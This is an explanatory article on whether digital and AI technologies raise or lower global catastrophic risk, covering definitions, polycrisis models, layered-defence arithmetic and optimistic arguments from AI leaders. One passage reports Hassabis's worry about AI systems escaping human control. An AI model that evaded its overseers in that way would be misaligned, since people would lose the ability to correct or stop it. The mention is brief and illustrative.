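# Do digital and AI technologies reduce or add to global catastrophic risk and linked crises?

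## What counts as a catastrophic risk, and which technologies are in question

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of a catastrophic loss of life and well-being worldwide. The usual examples are pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is now often listed with them. Digital technologies also help protect people. Meteorologists use them to forecast storms, biologists to design vaccines, and governments to warn the public. People disagree about whether these technologies raise or lower the risk overall, partly because they define the terms differently. "AI" can mean a program that predicts rainfall or a general system that can write almost any software, and "catastrophe" can mean ten million deaths or human extinction.

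### Thresholds and definitions

Researchers have not agreed on how many deaths make a global catastrophe. Sundaram and Mani (2025) compare the main proposals in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster office and the International Science Council. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, whose 2008 edited book popularized the term, set the threshold at about 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss. A 2016 report from the Global Challenges Foundation raised it to 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. In 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed 25%, or about two billion people, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, to capture events without historical precedent.

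Whether any historical event counts as a catastrophe of this kind depends on the threshold. Covid-19 killed about 7 million people by the official count and perhaps 20 million by the upper estimates, so it may pass the lowest threshold but falls far short of the others. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed at most 100 million, or 5.4% of humanity at the time. The Black Death is the event most likely to have met the 10% threshold. Sundaram and Mani give its toll as more than half of the world's population, but that share matches the higher estimates for Europe alone, and other estimates put the worldwide loss near 10%. Sundaram and Mani call the 10% figure arbitrary but, like much of the field, use it as shorthand for the scale in question.

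The US Congress used a definition without a numerical threshold in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which describes events grave enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide (quoted in Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*). RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which followed from the Act, covers six threats: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

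Existential risk is a narrower category than global catastrophic risk. It is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Bostrom (2002) introduced the term in *Existential Risks*, where he sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as global but endurable, because humanity could eventually rebuild. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be existential under his definition even if it killed few people. The U.S. Code's definition covers only extinction. Most authors treat existential risks as the extreme end of global catastrophic risk, and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species* that only some global catastrophes would lead to extinction.

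Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down because disturbance spreads through its connections. The definition concerns how harm spreads and sets no minimum for the damage. When the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in the Suez Canal in March 2021, it held up trade worth billions of dollars, which was a systemic effect but far from a global catastrophe. A polycrisis is a set of causally entangled crises in several systems, whose joint harm differs from, and usually exceeds, the sum of their separate harms.

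### Two lines of research

Bostrom's essay treated technology as the main source of existential risk. He argued that humanity had probably faced no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century, other than a very rare asteroid or comet strike. He considered the first human-made risk to be the first atomic test, which some physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere. The fear proved groundless, but he counted the test as a risk because nobody could be certain beforehand. He tentatively ranked misused nanotechnology, nuclear war, a badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered virus above natural disease and asteroids as possible causes of sudden extinction.

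A year later the British astronomer Martin Rees reached a similar view by different reasoning. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) feared that biological and computer technology would give individuals the destructive power that only nuclear states had held. He doubted that millions of people would ever each be able to end the world. He thought it more plausible that small groups or loners would cause repeated disasters, and that society would decay under the strain. His book of that year put the odds that present civilisation survives the century at "no better than fifty-fifty" (quoted in *End of the world?*, Issues in Science and Technology). This estimate concerns civilisation in its present form, so it is not directly comparable with an estimate of extinction. According to a review in the South China Morning Post, Rees also held that societies were becoming easier to hurt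 because they were growing more interdependent and more reliant on technology.

Research on systemic risk developed separately from research on global catastrophic risk. Economists and students of complex systems studied how banks, power grids and supply chains fail together, mostly with smaller disasters in mind. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched a bibliographic database for every document that mentions global catastrophic or existential risk, found 3,437, and grouped the relevant ones by the references they share. AI was the largest single-hazard topic, with climate change close behind. The cluster on pandemics treated AI as both a help and a danger to global health. Jehn and colleagues recommend closer ties with the study of systemic risk, which suggests that the two fields are not yet well connected.

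### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Early work on catastrophe tended to examine dangers one at a time and focus on how likely each was. Researchers who study ordinary disasters instead divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In a river flood, the hazard is the harmful event itself, a surge of water sent down the valley by heavy rain upstream. Exposure is what lies in its path, such as the houses, roads and people on the flood plain. Vulnerability is how badly the water damages what it reaches. If two streets are at the same height, the same flood will do much more harm to one with basement flats and no warning siren than to one with raised wiring, an evacuation plan and insured owners.

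A common formula defines risk as hazard multiplied by vulnerability, with exposure either a third factor or part of vulnerability. Because the factors are multiplied, a severe hazard does little harm where almost nothing is exposed or vulnerable, while a moderate one can do enormous harm in a fragile place. In 2018, Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues applied the formula to existential risk, arguing that an extreme outcome can come from an extreme hazard or from extreme vulnerability to a lesser one. Sundaram and Mani describe a study that applies this idea to volcanoes. It identified places where shipping lanes, submarine cables and other critical systems cluster near active volcanoes. According to the study, an eruption there could have worldwide effects even if it were far smaller than a supervolcano's.

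Digital technology can affect any of these elements. In the flooded valley, a better weather model gives residents an extra day to leave, which lowers exposure. A software fault that opens a dam's gates creates a new hazard. Moving the town's payments, medical records and emergency calls to a single data centre on the flood plain makes the town more vulnerable, even though each service works better in normal conditions. Some researchers add response as a fourth element, since a botched evacuation or a panicked export ban can do further damage.

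Technology may also stop a chain of events partway, before it becomes a global catastrophe. Shahar Avin and colleagues, whose method Sundaram and Mani summarise, trace such a chain for an asteroid strike: no one can deflect the asteroid, the impact throws up a dust cloud over a large area, and the loss of sunlight cuts food production. Telescopes and rockets are relevant to preventing the impact. Producing food without sunlight would address the loss of food production, and would help as much after a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war.

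### The technologies

*Digital infrastructure* is the equipment and services that other activities run on: telephone and data networks, cloud computing (computers that firms rent out over the internet), sensors and satellites, and social media. Most of it predates the current wave of AI and would exist without it. It affects catastrophic risk mainly by connecting people and organisations. The same network can carry a tsunami warning or a false rumour to a million phones, and an outage at a large cloud provider stops many otherwise unrelated businesses at once.

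*Narrow AI tools* learn from data to do one kind of task. A weather model uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state hours or days ahead. A protein model uses a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, to predict the shape the chain will fold into. People can still misuse a narrow tool, since a program that helps chemists avoid toxic compounds could also help someone find them, but the range of uses is limited and fairly easy to list in advance.

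*Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train them on very large amounts of text, code and images, then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. The models that qualify change every few months, so a finding about the frontier models of two years ago may describe abilities that cheap models now have.

In late 2026 a single frontier model can write and repair software, work on research mathematics, interpret scientific papers, search for weaknesses in computer systems and argue persuasively. Given a computer and tools, it can also work as an agent, breaking a goal into steps, carrying them out, checking the results and trying again, sometimes for hours. Its reliability is uneven, and a model that solves a very hard problem may mishandle an easier one that requires judging what the user wanted. It cannot do physical work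 itself, so laboratory and factory tasks still need people or machines. The range of a model's abilities matters as much for the study of risk as its skill at any one task. An ability that helps a hospital find a flaw in its own network also helps an intruder find it, and the developer cannot list every use in advance.

These categories overlap in practice. Frontier models run in cloud data centres, and an agent may use a protein model as a tool. But applying evidence about one category to another requires an argument. Good results from a flood-forecasting program are little evidence of whether general-purpose agents are safe, and the misuse of a chatbot is no reason to distrust flood forecasts.

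### What "reduce" and "add" mean

A technology's net effect is the total risk with it minus the total risk there would have been without it. The technology reduces risk if its net effect is negative and adds to risk if it is positive. Each individual benefit or harm is a gross effect.

A technology can reduce one catastrophic risk and still increase the total. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, the physicist Edward Teller once suggested keeping a fleet of nuclear missiles in orbit to destroy any asteroid that threatened the Earth. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least one kilometre wide strikes about once in 500,000 years, or a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. Suppose the missiles eliminated that risk but created a 1 in 1,000 chance per century, a figure invented for illustration, of nuclear catastrophe through an accident, a theft or a crisis in orbit. The total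 risk from the two sources would then be five times as high as before.

Real cases are harder because the same knowledge can often be used to help or to harm. Bostrom's example was a team in Australia that tried to make a contraceptive virus for pest control and accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. He expected genetic research to bring better cures and vaccines as well, but saw no guarantee that defence would keep pace with attack. BBVA OpenMind's *Technological Wild Cards* similarly says that scientific progress may now be the source of both the gravest dangers and many of the remedies.

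Estimates of a technology's effect also depend on what "without the technology" means. A new weather model can be compared with the forecasts meteorologists already had, which are on record. A frontier model that explains some step in biology should be compared with what a person could learn from textbooks, a search engine and perhaps an older model, since only the extra help counts as the model's effect. The internet as a whole has almost no usable comparison, because no modern economy has stayed offline and a world that had never built the network would differ from ours in too many other ways.

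A technology can prevent more deaths than it causes, year after year, and still make a global catastrophe more likely. Suppose a country joins its regional power grids. Each region can then borrow electricity when its own supply falls short, so small blackouts become rarer, but a large enough fault can now spread across the whole country. Over thirty ordinary years, the joined grid may save lives every winter without any recorded harm. Global catastrophic risk concerns the very worst outcomes, which such records seldom contain.

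## How researchers model crises that feed one another

A large fault in an interconnected power grid soon affects other systems. Hospitals run short of generator fuel, shops cannot take card payments, and water pumps stop. These failures can then delay repairs to the grid, because its engineers need fuel and working telephones. Researchers who study linked crises describe such chains in general terms so they can compare a blackout with a banking panic or a pandemic and look for places to break the chain.

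### The word "polycrisis"

The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined "polycrisis" in a book that appeared in English in 1999. They argued that the connections among humanity's many problems and conflicts were its most vital problem, more than any single threat. In the 2010s the sustainability scholar Mark Swilling used the word for crises in the world economy that multiply one another's impact. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, applied it to Europe's simultaneous troubles over migration, finance and Brexit. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the historian Adam Tooze and the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, used it for the combined effects of the war, the pandemic and climate change. The World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos in January 2023 spread it among business leaders and politicians, and UN agencies also adopted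 it.

Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) thought "polycrisis" had become a buzzword, and in *Global polycrisis* they tried to define it precisely. Their definition requires crises to be causally entangled, so two crises that merely happen in the same year do not qualify. The crises must also already be causing harm, whereas systemic risk refers to possible future harm and often involves a single system. A polycrisis can reach the scale of a global catastrophe, but most of what they describe is far smaller.

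### Stresses, triggers and the loss of equilibrium

Lawrence and colleagues first model a single system, which they picture as a ball in a valley. Disturbances push the ball around, and feedbacks that counteract change roll it back towards the bottom. In ordinary times, the system therefore stays within a familiar range. For example, grain prices rise after a poor harvest, farmers sow more, and prices fall again.

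Stresses are slow processes that make the valley shallower over years or decades. They include pressures, such as a community's long-standing grievance; contradictions, as when unregulated markets damage the environment they depend on; and vulnerabilities that a system acquires as it grows more complex. A trigger is a fast event, lasting days or months, that knocks the ball out of the valley. In this model, a crisis needs both a stress and a trigger, because in a deep valley the same event would be only a passing shock.

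In the financial crisis of 2008–9, the stresses were the worldwide trade in opaque securities based on overvalued housing, and the growing ties between the large institutions that held those securities. The trigger was the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Central banks ended the crisis by rescuing major banks, cutting interest rates sharply and injecting money into their economies. The world economy settled into a different equilibrium of weak demand, low growth and very low interest rates, which lasted until Covid-19.

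In this model, a crisis is the time the ball spends outside any valley, when the system behaves unpredictably and many people suffer. It ends when the ball rolls back or settles somewhere else. The new resting place may be worse, since a stable system can cause immense suffering, as slavery did for centuries. A return to the old valley may also leave people no safer. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global Systemic Stresses*, judge that health systems returned to roughly their old state after Covid-19, but with exhausted staff and more vaccine misinformation, which made another pandemic crisis more likely.

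In *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis*, Cascade Institute researchers Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon (2024) advise analysts to concentrate on stresses such as drought, which can be measured, because nobody can predict where lightning will strike. They give the example of Canada's record wildfires of 2023, which several politicians blamed on lightning and campfires. Those occur every year, and the politicians ignored the slower changes that had made the fires so destructive. The advice is sensible, but it depends on measurements that do not yet exist for most global systems. The researchers acknowledge that analysts still need workable indicators of whether such a system is in equilibrium. Without them, an analyst can always conclude after a crisis that the system must have been under stress.

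### Three pathways between systems

In their work on polycrisis, Lawrence and colleagues drew on ecology to move from analysing one system to analysing several. In 2018, Juan Rocha and colleagues had compared 30 types of abrupt ecosystem change and sorted the causal pathways between them. Lawrence and colleagues applied three of these pathways to human affairs.

*Common stresses* weaken two or more systems at once. An ageing population brings more patients to hospitals and also shrinks the workforce that pays for their care. Two crises can therefore happen close together without either causing the other.

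In a *domino effect*, a crisis in one system goes on to worsen the stresses in another or trigger a crisis there. Covid-19, for example, deepened economic inequality, and heavy government spending in response to the pandemic helped set off inflation.

*Feedbacks between systems* occur when crises affect each other in a loop. For example, a pandemic can overwhelm hospitals, which makes the pandemic worse. The authors also describe a longer loop in which economic turmoil helps nationalist leaders gain power, the leaders cut their countries off from trade, and the resulting hardship feeds the grievances they rely on. A loop can also dampen a crisis. If a stock-market crash knocked out a communication system, the outage might slow the panic selling. The authors worry more about loops that amplify crises, because each crisis may then be impossible to resolve until the other is resolved.

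The pathways need different remedies. Cutting or buffering the connection between two systems can stop a domino effect, but it doesn't relieve a common stress, which would weaken both systems even if they were not connected.

Harm also needs a carrier and a route to spread. Lawrence and colleagues identify energy, matter, living organisms and information as the carriers. The routes, which they call conduits, include shipping lanes, air routes, pipelines, power lines, financial systems and data networks. Digital networks are conduits for information, which in this scheme includes money, computer code and laws as well as news. These networks also encourage uniformity, since people on several continents use the same operating systems and social media platforms. Lawrence and colleagues compare the result to a field planted with a single crop, where one disease can destroy every plant. Systems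 that are both densely connected and uniform are especially prone to sudden change.

### Covid-19, the war in Ukraine and climate change

Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon apply the model to the crises of the early 2020s in three stages. In the first stage, growing contact between people and animals was a stress, and the transfer of a virus to humans was the trigger. Fast global transport was a second stress because it turned what might have been a local outbreak into a pandemic.

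In the second stage, the pandemic disrupted supply chains. These disruptions triggered global inflation in an economy already under stress. The authors thought inflation could cause bank failures and a global financial crisis.

The war in Ukraine enters in the third stage. Together with broken supply chains and commodity shortages, it added to inflation, while extreme weather from climate change made the shortages worse. The map then shows harvests failing in several major farming regions, a jump in food prices, and famine. If a financial crisis struck at the same time, poor states could lose the capacity to govern, and civil violence could follow. The pandemic, the war and the inflation happened, but the later steps are projections, and the map gives no probability for any of them.

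Digital systems are rarely causes in this account, but they carried many of the links between crises. Phones spread rumours about the virus. Orders, freight bookings and payments pass over data networks, so a jump in the price of wheat reaches an importer within seconds, although the grain takes weeks to arrive. The same networks also limited the harm. Scientists published the virus's genome online in January 2020, before most countries had recorded a case, and video calls let many offices keep working through lockdowns. The institute's basic diagrams cannot show such benefits because every arrow means that one thing promotes another. An analyst who used them to judge a technology would therefore find its harms but no benefits to weigh against them.

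An arrow also shows little about what would happen if someone removed the cause it represents. Many arrows point at inflation in the authors' map, and they note that this can mean two things. Each cause may have been sufficient by itself, in which case removing one would leave inflation in place. Or the causes may have worked only in combination, in which case removing any one would have prevented it. If better forecasting software had kept supply chains running in 2021, inflation would still have come in the first case but not in the second. The diagram looks the same in both cases, so economists would need data on prices and trade to determine which one holds.

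### Objections to "polycrisis"

The word "polycrisis" drew criticism as soon as it became popular. In 2023, the political scientist Daniel Drezner called polycrisis arguments neo-Malthusian, meaning that they blame social troubles on population growth and dwindling resources. The columnist Andreas Kluth objected that crises have intersected before and that we don't need a new word for it. The economist Farwa Sial argued that the idea hides the capitalist interests at the root of the crises.

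Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Scott Janzwood replied in an essay, *Earth's Polycrisis Is No Mere Illusion*, that the idea can prompt urgent research into how global crises interact. In the 2024 paper, they and their co-authors discuss the objections in more detail and reject the neo-Malthusian label as a misrepresentation. Their list of stresses includes inequality and excessive debt as well as resource scarcity, and many of the loops they draw include nationalism. Drezner's charge therefore fits only part of the theory. They partly accept the objection about capitalism, since they too blame market-driven globalization for making economies more uniform and more tightly connected.

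Kluth's objection is harder to answer. Lawrence and colleagues agree that there were earlier polycrises, and name the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008–9. They argue that the present one is new because human activity is now pushing the climate and ecosystems out of their former equilibrium, and because the world is far more connected. Internet use rose from almost nobody in 1980 to 60% of people in 2020, and the value of world merchandise trade grew twelvefold between 1980 and 2022, though that figure is not adjusted for inflation. Crises therefore have more routes along which to spread. To show that linked crises also do more harm than they once did, researchers would have to compare their joint damage across decades, which Lawrence and colleagues do not attempt.

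### From linked crises to global catastrophe

Most research on polycrises concerns inflation, hunger and unrest, which cause great suffering without killing a tenth of humanity. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, connect this research to the study of the worst outcomes. They start from the global system, meaning the world's economic, political, social and cultural relations and the materials that people extract and move. Most people depend on this system to stay alive, so it shapes almost every global catastrophic risk, including those that begin outside it. After an asteroid strike, for example, food stocks, trade and governments would determine how many people starve in the following years. Arnscheidt and colleagues allow a few exceptions, such as an exotic physical event that would destroy the Earth regardless of the state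 of society.

They divide the sources of catastrophic risk into four categories, the first two of which are familiar from the study of ordinary disasters:

- *Hazards* such as asteroids and volcanoes come from outside the global system, but climate change, nuclear weapons and advanced AI come from within it, because companies and governments gain from the activities that create them.
- *Vulnerability* varies across the global system, and a part that could withstand one hazard may be fragile in the face of another.
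- *Amplification* is the process by which the damage grows after the hazard has struck. A nuclear war could cool the climate and starve people in countries that no bomb had hit.
- *Latent risk* lies dormant until conditions change. If governments cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and then suddenly stopped, the suppressed warming would arrive very quickly.

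Arnscheidt and colleagues think that vulnerability has been growing, and point to three trends. The world is more interconnected, with air passengers rising from 2 billion a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. It is less diverse, with food production relying on a few grain species and a few exporting countries. It also depends more on technology that no single person fully understands. They expect AI in agriculture to deepen this dependence. A farm that runs on automated advice may produce more every year, but if its managers forget how to work without the software, they create a risk that stays hidden until the software fails.

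The authors acknowledge that all three trends, like the joined power grid, also protect people against smaller shocks. They suggest that the harm outweighs this protection in the largest disasters, but they give only reasons for this view and do not measure the harm against the protection.

Latent risk matters most after a collapse. The industrial revolution relied on easy-to-reach coal and oil, and people have since burned much of it. Survivors who lost modern technology might therefore be unable to rebuild it. Small, scattered groups could then die out even on a habitable Earth, so a disaster that many people survived might still lead to extinction. The authors call this reasoning speculative.

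Arnscheidt and colleagues also warn that talk of a "global system" can hide who is responsible. Seventy-eight companies and state producers account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Reducing vulnerability may require changes to whole networks, but a few identifiable organisations could do much to reduce the hazards.

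### Mapping the traps

Researchers have little data on how global processes interact, so they often ask experts. In *Evolution of the polycrisis* (2023), Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues looked for "Anthropocene traps", practices that helped people at first but later became harmful and hard to abandon. (The Anthropocene is the present age, in which human activity shapes the whole planet.) Their example is antibiotics, which doctors and farmers came to rely on. Resistance spread while monitoring was poor, and health systems now cannot do without drugs that are losing their effect.

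The team worked mainly at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, a Swedish research institute, between 2020 and 2022. Twenty-eight people answered a questionnaire sent to the centre's staff, suggesting 61 important global processes. After a series of seminars on evolution, ten of the eventual authors submitted written proposals for traps, which participants in two workshops merged and trimmed. To qualify, a process had to have started out useful, be harming or threatening human well-being worldwide, and have a mechanism that makes escape harder. Three authors then assessed each trap using data, published studies and their own judgement, with comments from the rest.

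The resulting list has 14 traps, including overconsumption, short-term thinking, chemical pollution, weapons of mass destruction, misinformation and reliance on automation. The team placed each trap on a scale of four phases, from the first innovation to full entrapment, and judged 12 of them to be in an advanced phase. Four of those 12 are on the border between the third and fourth phases. The team also judged how each trap affects every other, and rated 45% of the pairwise interactions as reinforcing and only 3% as dampening.

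These percentages partly reflect how the team chose its list. It looked only for processes that turn harmful and are hard to escape, so it is unsurprising that most of those it found were far advanced. It did not look for processes that protect people, such as vaccination or disaster insurance, which might have added more dampening links. Some of the traps also overlap. The team describes short-term thinking as reinforcing other traps, and overconsumption, the pursuit of economic growth and the overuse of the Earth's resources are hard to separate. The remaining half or so of the interactions were labelled "neutral or uncertain", a class that combines pairs with no effect and pairs the experts could not judge.

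Expert mapping of this kind can suggest which connections deserve study, but it cannot show how strong they are or how likely a catastrophe is. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues call their assessment a first step and invite others to test it. Surveys can reach far more people, but respondents tend to name whatever is in the news. Only four of the top ten risks in the World Economic Forum's 2023 report were still in the top ten a year later, as Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon point out, although the slow processes behind global risk cannot have changed that much in a year.

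### Layers of defence

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg took a more arithmetical approach in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They observed that a disaster must get past three layers of defence before it can end humanity. Prevention keeps it from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. For a single kind of disaster, the chance of extinction is the product of three probabilities:

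P(extinction) = P(origin) × P(global spread) × P(extinction given spread)

The second factor is the chance that the disaster spreads worldwide once it starts. Halving any one factor halves the total, so a society that can do little about one factor can gain just as much by halving another.

In an example with invented numbers, an engineered pathogen has a 0.10 chance of being released over some period, a release has a 0.20 chance of spreading worldwide, and a worldwide outbreak has a 0.05 chance of ending in extinction. Multiplying these gives a 0.0010 chance of extinction, or one in a thousand. If AI helped laboratories prevent accidents, it might lower the first factor to 0.08. But if it also sped up the disruption of supply chains and public services, it might raise the second to 0.30. The chance of extinction would then be 0.08 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.0012. Extinction would be a fifth more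 likely even though releases were a fifth less likely, so someone who counted only releases would wrongly conclude that AI had made the world safer.

The second factor can also rise without anything getting worse. Suppose AI prevents only clumsy releases that would have died out anyway. The chance of a release falls from 0.10 to 0.08, while the chance of a release that spreads stays at 0.02. The second factor rises from 0.20 to 0.25 (0.02 divided by 0.08), but the product is still 0.0010. An analyst who saw this rise might conclude that AI had weakened the response, when it had only prevented releases that would not have spread. In this example, the total risk would increase only if the second factor rose above 0.25.

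Linked crises create a further difficulty because the same conditions can weaken several layers of defence at once. Suppose war and peace are equally likely. In peace, the chance of a release is 0.05 and the chance that it spreads is 0.10, while in war they are 0.15 and 0.30. The averages are 0.10 and 0.20, as before, and multiplying them gives a 0.020 chance of a worldwide outbreak. But the true chance is 0.025, the average of 0.005 in peace and 0.045 in war. Analysts who estimate each layer separately and multiply the results would understate the danger, because most releases would happen in wartime, when the response is weaker. The formula still holds if the second factor is the chance of spread under the conditions in which releases actually occur.

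### Objections to "existential risk"

Some critics object to the goal of such calculations. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. They traced it to three ideas: that humanity should use technology to transcend its biological limits, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, and that the far future matters most in deciding what to do now. Few people hold all three ideas, but they shape the usual definition of existential risk, which counts the loss of humanity's long-term potential alongside extinction. If that potential means a vast, technologically advanced civilisation, a world that lived comfortably but permanently gave up advanced AI might count as an existential catastrophe.

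Cremer and Kemp also feared that the approach could justify dangerous remedies, such as mass surveillance, for the sake of an enormous future. They recommended studying how people might die out separately from the question of which future would be best, and giving a wider public a say in policy. Defenders of the field reply that people can want to prevent extinction without being utilitarians or hoping to settle space, since extinction would kill everyone now alive. That reply works for extinction, but the broader definition still requires a judgement about which futures are worth having. Arnscheidt and colleagues, who include Kemp and Sandberg, avoid the term for this reason and write about global catastrophe, collapse and extinction instead.

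Whether a technology appears to reduce risk can depend on which outcome is measured. In the invented pathogen case, AI raised the chance of a worldwide outbreak from 0.020 to 0.024. But it might also help survivors grow food and make medicines, lowering the chance of extinction after such an outbreak from 0.05 to 0.04. AI would then make a global catastrophe more likely but slightly reduce the overall chance of extinction, from 0.0010 to 0.00096.

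## The case that AI will lower the total risk

In the invented pathogen case, AI strengthened one layer of defence a little and weakened another. People who expect AI to lower the total risk think its benefits will be far larger than that. They argue that humanity already faces dangers it handles badly, such as pandemics and climate change, in large part because useful knowledge is scarce and research is slow. If so, machines that speed up research would reduce many dangers at once, and doing without them would be dangerous too.

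Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, told TIME that he would be very worried about society if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*). "I think we need the cavalry today," he said. He hoped that within ten years or so AI might help cure perhaps all diseases and develop new energy sources. He doubted that countries would act together fast enough on climate change and saw more technology as the only way out.

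### Research as the bottleneck

The best evidence for this view comes from a narrow tool, DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold. A protein's shape largely determines what it does in the body, but an average protein could in principle fold into about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to check. Over several decades, biologists had worked out about 150,000 real structures with expensive equipment such as electron microscopes. AlphaFold learned from these to predict the shape of an unfamiliar protein in seconds. DeepMind then spent a year predicting the structures of some 200 million proteins and put them in a free database with the European Bioinformatics Institute.

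In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis calls protein folding a "root node" problem, one whose solution opens up whole branches of research. He also counts fusion energy and the design of new materials as root node problems. He says a problem suits current AI methods if the answer lies in a huge space of combinations, if there is enough data or a good enough simulator to learn the layout of that space, and if researchers can state exactly what to maximise or minimise.

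In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, extends the argument from narrow tools to general models. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks how much extra intelligence would speed up each kind of work. More brilliant theorists may add little to a field that lacks data, just as more pilots add nothing to an air force with no spare planes.

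Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in the field. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or the length of experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

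He does not expect a hundred years of progress in one year, because cells and animals grow at their own pace, experiments often have to run one after another, and clinical trials take time. He also acknowledges that the whole forecast is guesswork. Its weakest part may be the choice of examples. His list includes successful ideas like CRISPR, which look obvious in hindsight, but leaves out the clever ideas that failed after years in the laboratory.

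Amodei's forecasts about infectious disease, food and climate matter more for global catastrophic risk than many of his others, such as the end of most cancers. He notes that mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 won approval in nine months, and thinks two would arguably have been enough. Getting a vaccine seven months sooner in a worse pandemic could save millions of lives. Better crops would leave more food in reserve after a failed harvest, and cheaper clean energy would slow warming. But he predicts reliable prevention and treatment only for *natural* infectious disease. The same advances in biology could help someone design a pathogen, so some researchers would speed up protective tools ahead of other technologies.

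Both men also warn about AI. Amodei describes a world in which everything goes right. Hassabis worries most about people who misuse AI and about systems that escape human control, and he told Perrigo that nobody yet knows how large the second risk is. They therefore claim that AI will make the world much safer if its developers and governments handle it well. Hassabis was still optimistic in February 2026, telling Fortune (2026) that he expected a "golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years.

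Both also have money at stake. Hassabis runs all of Google's AI work as well as Isomorphic, a startup that, according to Fortune, aims to solve all disease with AI. James Manyika, who interviewed him for *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, is a senior Google executive. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI, which was one reason he usually talked about risks instead. But warnings can be good for business too. Fortune (2026) described his long essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that January, as partly a marketing message, because Anthropic's safety work also makes its models more reliable for business customers, though the magazine did not question his sincerity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei caricatured people more worried than himself and asked for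 too little action. The forecasts deserve more caution than AlphaFold's record, which outside scientists can check.

### A count of the UN's development goals

An older and broader version of the optimistic case concerns social progress in general. The UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which cover matters such as hunger, clean water and peace, are divided into 169 targets. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2019) looked for published evidence that AI could help or hinder each target. They used expert elicitation, in which specialists weigh the evidence and agree on a judgement for each target. In the first version, they found that AI could support 128 targets and might inhibit 58. The version published in *Nature Communications* in 2020 raised these counts to 134 and 59, which the team also gives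 in its own account of the work, *Opportunities and challenges of AI to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals*.

The two counts add up to 193, so at least 24 targets must appear in both. The Science|Business article *Artificial intelligence is set to help achieve UN's sustainable development goals* mentions electricity grids that use AI to match demand with renewable supply as a benefit. It lists growing inequality, biased election outcomes and political instability as harms.

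The tally does not show that AI does more good than harm, because it counts each target once, however large the effect. A better way to measure urban air pollution counts as much as a threat to political stability. The study also predates the general-purpose chatbots that appeared from late 2022, so it is now mainly useful as a record of what specialists expected from earlier systems. A later review, *A panoramic view and swot analysis of artificial intelligence* (2021), sorted AI's prospects for the goals into strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats. That format also lists benefits and dangers without weighing them against each other.

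### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids, since one of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from going through a single transition, and it does not generally grow with the time the transition takes. Going through a risky transition to advanced AI could therefore lower the total risk if it ended a long exposure to other dangers.

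Suppose, with invented numbers, that all causes other than AI carry a 0.2% chance of global catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through one year is 0.998, and the chance of getting through a hundred is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82. The risk over the century is therefore about 18%. Now suppose that the transition to advanced AI has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe but removes every other danger if it succeeds. A society that made the transition at once would face a total risk of 5%. One that refused because 5% sounded reckless would face more than three times as much. The result changes with the assumptions:

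| Transition to advanced AI | Total risk over 100 years |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Now, at 5% risk; ends all other dangers | 5% |
| Now, at 5% risk; halves the other dangers | 14% |
| Now, at 5% risk; leaves the other dangers unchanged | 22% |
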